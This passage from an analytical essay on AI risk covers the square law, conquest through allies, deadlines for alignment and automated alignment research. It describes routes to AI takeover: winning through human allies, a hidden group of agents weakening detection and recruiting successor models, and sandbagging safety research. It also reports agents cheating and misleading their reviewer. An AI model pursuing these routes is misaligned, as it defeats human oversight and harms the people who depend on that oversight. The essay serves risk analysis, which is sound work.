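Still, the square law puts a small, fast force at a disadvantage. If AI control let each drone find and hit targets ten times as quickly, that speed would make up for having only about a third as many drones, since √10 is about 3.2. The side with the drone factories could probably build enough extra drones to offset that advantage.

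It also shows why divided opponents are so vulnerable. Suppose a force of 100 faces 1,000 enemies in ten groups of 100. If all ten groups fight together, its soldiers must be 100 times as effective to match them. If it can fight the groups one at a time, its soldiers need to be only ten times as effective, because it faces 100² ten times instead of 1,000² once. If it persuades four groups to change sides, it has 500 against 600, and its soldiers need to be only 1.44 times as effective.

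(600 ÷ 500)² = 1.44

Recruiting those four groups does more for the small force than making its own soldiers 50 times better.

### Winning with other people's soldiers

Cortés, Afonso and the Company won in much the same way. They found local people with a grievance or an ambition and offered to help. Most of these allies were thinking about a familiar rival and didn't see the newcomers as the greater danger. The winners also had a base that their enemies couldn't easily take, such as a fleet, a fortified port or a friendly city. Most modern companies, by contrast, have no army and operate under governments that would stop them from raising one.

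If an AI won like this, the war might look like one group of people fighting another. AI Impacts suggests imagining people with AI advisers who defeat people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in control. A government that feared a rival might give its AI control of more weapons each year and see each step as a sensible precaution. The AI would not need to outnumber humanity, because its human allies would provide soldiers, power stations and factories for as long as the alliance lasted.

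That also makes the number of copies less important than it is in Karnofsky's argument. A thousand copies advising the right generals might be more dangerous than a hundred million answering customers' questions, though a large population could approach many more potential allies and would be more useful to each of them.

People today have some advantages over the Aztecs. They built the AI, they can study it, and they have argued for decades about whether it might turn on them. The Tlaxcalans had known the Spaniards for less than a year when they helped them escape from Tenochtitlan, and had no equivalent of an off switch to use once the Aztecs were beaten. A government could cut the power to its AI, unless it was relying on that AI to hold off a human enemy.

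## What follows for when alignment must succeed?

Alignment means getting an AI to follow people's intentions and respect human values. Many writers on AI risk say it must succeed before superintelligence arrives, because people probably couldn't correct an AI far cleverer than they are. If many copies of a human-level AI are enough to overpower humanity, alignment must succeed before anyone runs human-level AI in large numbers, even if superintelligence is still years away.

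The earlier deadline at least comes with an easier task, because the AI to be aligned is only about as clever as its makers. Meeting it wouldn't remove the need to align superintelligence later. But what people should watch in the meantime, and which policies would help, depend on how capable AI has to be before it becomes dangerous.

| | If human-level copies are enough | If only superintelligence is enough |
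|---|---|---|
| Alignment must work before | anyone runs a human-level system in large numbers | anyone builds a system far beyond the best people |
| What to watch | how many copies run, what they have access to and how readily they cooperate | how capable the best models are and how fast they improve |
| Policies that matter most | limits on how many copies run and who runs them, and a variety of models | limits on the pace of capability |

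### How long after the first copy?

One misaligned copy in a laboratory wouldn't be a catastrophe, any more than one dishonest employee is. The time left after it appears depends on how quickly the number of copies grows. In the earlier example of an expensive first human-level AI, OpenAI's computing budget would pay for 1,900 copies at first and 760,000 two years later, a 20-fold increase each year. After t years, the number of copies would be:

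1,900 × 20^t

At that rate the population would reach a million after about 2.1 years and 300 million after about 4. Whether AI would need a million copies or 300 million to overpower humanity therefore changes the deadline for alignment by less than two years. The computing power each copy needs at the start matters more. If a human-level AI needed only as much as today's best models, the world's chips could run tens of millions of copies almost immediately, and alignment would have to work before the first release.

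### Limits on copies and limits on capability

Suppose governments agreed to stop all work on more capable AI just after the first human-level system appeared. They would have stopped in time if only superintelligence is dangerous. But if human-level systems could overpower humanity through numbers, the danger could keep growing during the pause, because companies could go on adding copies. At the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, there would be room for nearly 12 times as many copies after two years, even without more efficient software. A pause would still give alignment researchers time, but it would also need to limit the number of copies.

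Such a limit would be awkward to write because chips are easier to count than copies. If each chip could run 20 times as many copies a year later, a fixed limit on chips would let the population grow 20-fold. The chip limit would have to tighten every year, while the copies became more profitable. A strict limit could also lead to the second scenario in the Cold Takes essay, where an escaped AI has little competition for server space. That scenario depends on plenty of idle hardware, so a limit on copies would be safer if governments also knew who had the chips.

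Using a variety of models would help if copies of the same model tend to take the same side. If no model made up more than a fifth of the AI copies at work, a flaw in one model could turn at most a fifth of the copies against humanity. Variety would help much less against a superintelligence that could win alone, or if every developer used a training method that produced the same flaw.

Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about the pace of AI development. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want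 people to be able to slow development if they need to, but, as The Decoder points out, they didn't ask for a pause.

The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* objects that "pacing" could mean many different policies, and that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. The vagueness matters here because limits on the size of training runs and limits on the number of running copies could both count as pacing but address different dangers.

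Companies would also find it hard to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree on a joint framework immediately. They want coordination to last until progress on alignment and safety has demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. That test would suit either deadline if anyone could measure whether alignment is ahead.

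### Using human-level AI to align its successors

The earlier deadline is the biggest problem for people who plan to have human-level AI do the alignment research. If human-level AIs could overpower humanity through numbers, a large staff of AI researchers could itself be dangerous, so people would have to align it before it did that research. The plan avoids this problem if only superintelligence is dangerous, because human-level AI could then help with alignment before the danger arrived.

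OpenAI announced a plan of this kind in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the new team, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They proposed using AI to help judge work that people find hard to evaluate, searching the model for problematic behaviour, and testing their methods on models deliberately trained to be misaligned. They gave themselves four years to do this, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by the time of the announcement.

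OpenAI's plan depended on running many AI workers at once. By Epoch AI's method, a fifth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have run about 5 million digital workers, but the company's pledge applied only to the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, which was much smaller. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes the best case for using AI to help align a superintelligence. He thinks people could first build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts, then align a superintelligence faster with its help. The first step should be much easier than aligning a superintelligence, so he thinks it was a mistake to ask how hard that would be for people alone. People could keep checking the AI's work and step in only when they found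 something wrong.

But people have to be able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith describes two kinds of check that people usually combine, one of the work itself and one of whoever produced it. A detective believes a detailed alibi partly because the story is consistent and partly because the suspect doesn't seem able to invent one so good. People have less reason to be confident that an AI couldn't invent something equally convincing.

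Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating research that people can test by experiment or check mathematically, and less hopeful about questions that people can settle only by thinking about them, on which human experts often disagree. METR's recent tests, in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, suggest that he is right to distinguish between them. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest.

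### What automated researchers have done

Some of that experimental work has begun. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of whether models that help to build their successors could help as much with aligning them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking.

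Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result where the other agents could see it and tried again. For each test, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method had closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

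A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by ignoring a difficult test. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the top method did better than the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The improvements also carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison flatters the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents were very cheap. At about $4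 an hour each, running all five for 48 hours cost:

5 × 48 × $4 = $960

That would pay one of the human researchers, at $150 an hour, for less than a day.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8, which is two points higher on Epoch AI's index. After training on this data, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated check of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the gap in strength between the two models is small, and the early version had already had some alignment training.

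None of this work yet aligns AI well enough for us to trust millions of copies of it. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered, even the complete groups of agents closed less than 30 per cent of the gap on flattery. Ninety-eight per cent of the methods for that fault used the same basic technique, so adding agents might not have found a better one. The agents could also work only on faults for which somebody had built a test.

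Chen and colleagues worry that harder faults may appear only when agents work for days. Each experiment would then be slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. For example, no one could have reproduced the July attack in half an hour on one chip.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work on both alignment and capability under human supervision. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, people still decide what needs doing, and the agents do limited pieces of the work. The intern's record at OpenAI is uneven, with a 35 per cent success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. Both companies therefore have AI that helps with safety research,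 but neither has shown that its AI could run the research without people.

### Enough copies to help, enough to harm

A company that wants much faster safety research needs to run many copies of an AI, and running that many may be dangerous. Fortune (2026) describes the same tension over self-improving AI. Some people hope it will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear it.

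How bad the dilemma is depends partly on how many AI copies the research needs. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment full time (an invented figure), and a company wants the research to go ten times as fast. If progress rises with the number of researchers to the power of 0.5, the company needs 100 times as many researchers, or about 100,000 in all. If the exponent is 0.75, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, it needs about 22,000. Both figures are thousands of times smaller than Karnofsky's several hundred million, so there seems to be a wide range in which copies are useful but can't rival humanity in numbers.

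That is less reassuring if a small population with good access could do the harm. Alignment researchers need unusually good access. They would see how the company tests its models, write some of the data it trains them on, and know which kinds of misbehaviour it can't yet detect.

A company that forbade its AI copies to communicate might likewise be safer from a plot but get less research for its money. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap on flattery, down from 23.3 per cent. Each setup was run only once, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect.

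Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposal. At the same rate, a population of agents making a million attempts would try to mislead its reviewer about 5,000 times. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid being caught. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

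Faster safety research also doesn't help if capability research speeds up just as much. Suppose that, at the human pace, aligning a superintelligence would take 20 years and building one would take five. If copies make both ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and superintelligence arrives in six months. Alignment has to speed up four times as much as capability to finish at the same time. With a power of 0.5, that means increasing the number of alignment researchers by 16 times as large a factor:

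4² = 16

Companies are unlikely to hold back capability by accident, since they sell capability research. Carlsmith therefore treats doing so as part of the plan rather than an alternative to it.

One good reply to the dilemma is that weaker systems are easier to catch and correct, because they make clumsy mistakes and people can still understand most of what they do. Another is that companies can monitor and contain AI whose aims they don't fully trust, which might let them use it before they have solved alignment.

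Carlsmith thinks an AI able to cause a loss of control could also do alignment research as well as the top human experts, and that a rogue AI would eventually have to solve alignment for its own successors. So he expects that somebody would probably have an AI capable of this research for some time before any loss of control.

This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how long that time would be. People also might not be able to get the AI to do all that it could. An AI that was hiding its aims might deliberately do poor safety research or hold back its best ideas. The research would then seem harder than it was, and people might respond by running more copies of the AI.

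Mistakes in this research may also be harder to recover from than mistakes elsewhere. Carlsmith points out that when a capability experiment fails, the company can usually try again, but a flaw in the argument that a powerful AI is safe might allow no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try". If numbers are enough to overpower humanity, that try could be a decision to run ten times as many copies of a model that had behaved well for a year, and the people making the decision might not realize it was important.

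### Could the human-level stage be too short to matter?

Some people would say the earlier deadline makes little difference because AI won't stay at the human level for long. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for models behind the leading ones. If human-level AI soon built something much cleverer, there might never be many human-level copies. If 1,900 copies grew 20-fold a year, there would be about 8,500 after six months and 38,000 after a year.

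But the copies would have built the successor. If they were misaligned, they could give it their own aims, or fail to mention a fault they had noticed. Alignment must therefore still work before superintelligence, even if the human-level stage is short. A short stage makes it more important to align the AI that builds the successor, however few copies there are. That problem arrives before superintelligence does, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can't leave such problems to an aligned superintelligence.

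Other people think a takeover would need far more than human-level ability, no matter how many copies of an AI were running. This is quite plausible, because the copies would depend heavily on factories, power stations and people's consent. If so, people could recover from mistakes with human-level AI, and a few years of making them may be the best preparation for more capable AI.

Alignment can wait until AI reaches a given level of capability only if AI below that level couldn't take power by any route, including those in which governments hand over the weapons themselves. A government could also undermine this condition by accident. An AI that couldn't win in 2027 might be able to in 2032 without becoming any smarter, if people had given it control of more robots and drones in the meantime. A deadline based only on capability wouldn't account for this.

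### More than halfway to a takeover?

Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, wrote in August 2026 that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the publicly known cases of six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that its program would pass. She put the July attack more than halfway from those cases to a takeover because so many agents had worked together on such ambitious and deceptive projects. The figure is not her estimate of the probability of a takeover.

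The takeover she has in mind starts inside an AI company. She thinks that with another jump of the same size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of themselves running on the company's computers, and she expects the leading agents to be capable of this within about six months. The group could then weaken the systems meant to detect it and get newer models to cooperate with it. As the company handed over more of its work to agents, the group could come to control how the company built AI, which governments and armies might also depend on by then.

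Some readers doubted the later steps. One listed ways an AI might seize power, such as a sudden coup by robots, a biological threat or nuclear weapons, and thought most of them wouldn't be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to setting up the hidden group. A third asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no outside connections.

These doubts are reasonable, and a scale like Cotra's can't resolve them. It measures how far the agents' behaviour has come, but most of the remaining steps depend on people, who would have to miss the hidden group, keep supplying it with chips and give the company's AI to their armies. Even if we know how big a step it was from one agent cheating to a thousand cheating together, we may know little about how big a step it is from there to an army. Still, Cotra had expected something much smaller before she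 saw the records, and her surprise is some evidence of how fast the agents' behaviour is changing.

Her account also differs from Karnofsky's in that the agents that set up the hidden group would help more capable models overpower humanity later, rather than do it themselves. Redwood Research has similarly argued that cooperation among current systems could make a later takeover easier. The current systems would need neither large numbers nor human-level ability across the board. They would only need to leave behind something that lasts, such as a weakness in the company's security or a few bad examples in the data it uses to train the next model.

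This indirect danger could move the deadline even earlier, to before companies let AI do much of the work of building and guarding its successors. AI already does some of this work, though people still direct and check it. A company that discovered a hidden group of agents could shut it down in an afternoon, but would then have to recheck every model and security system the group had helped build.
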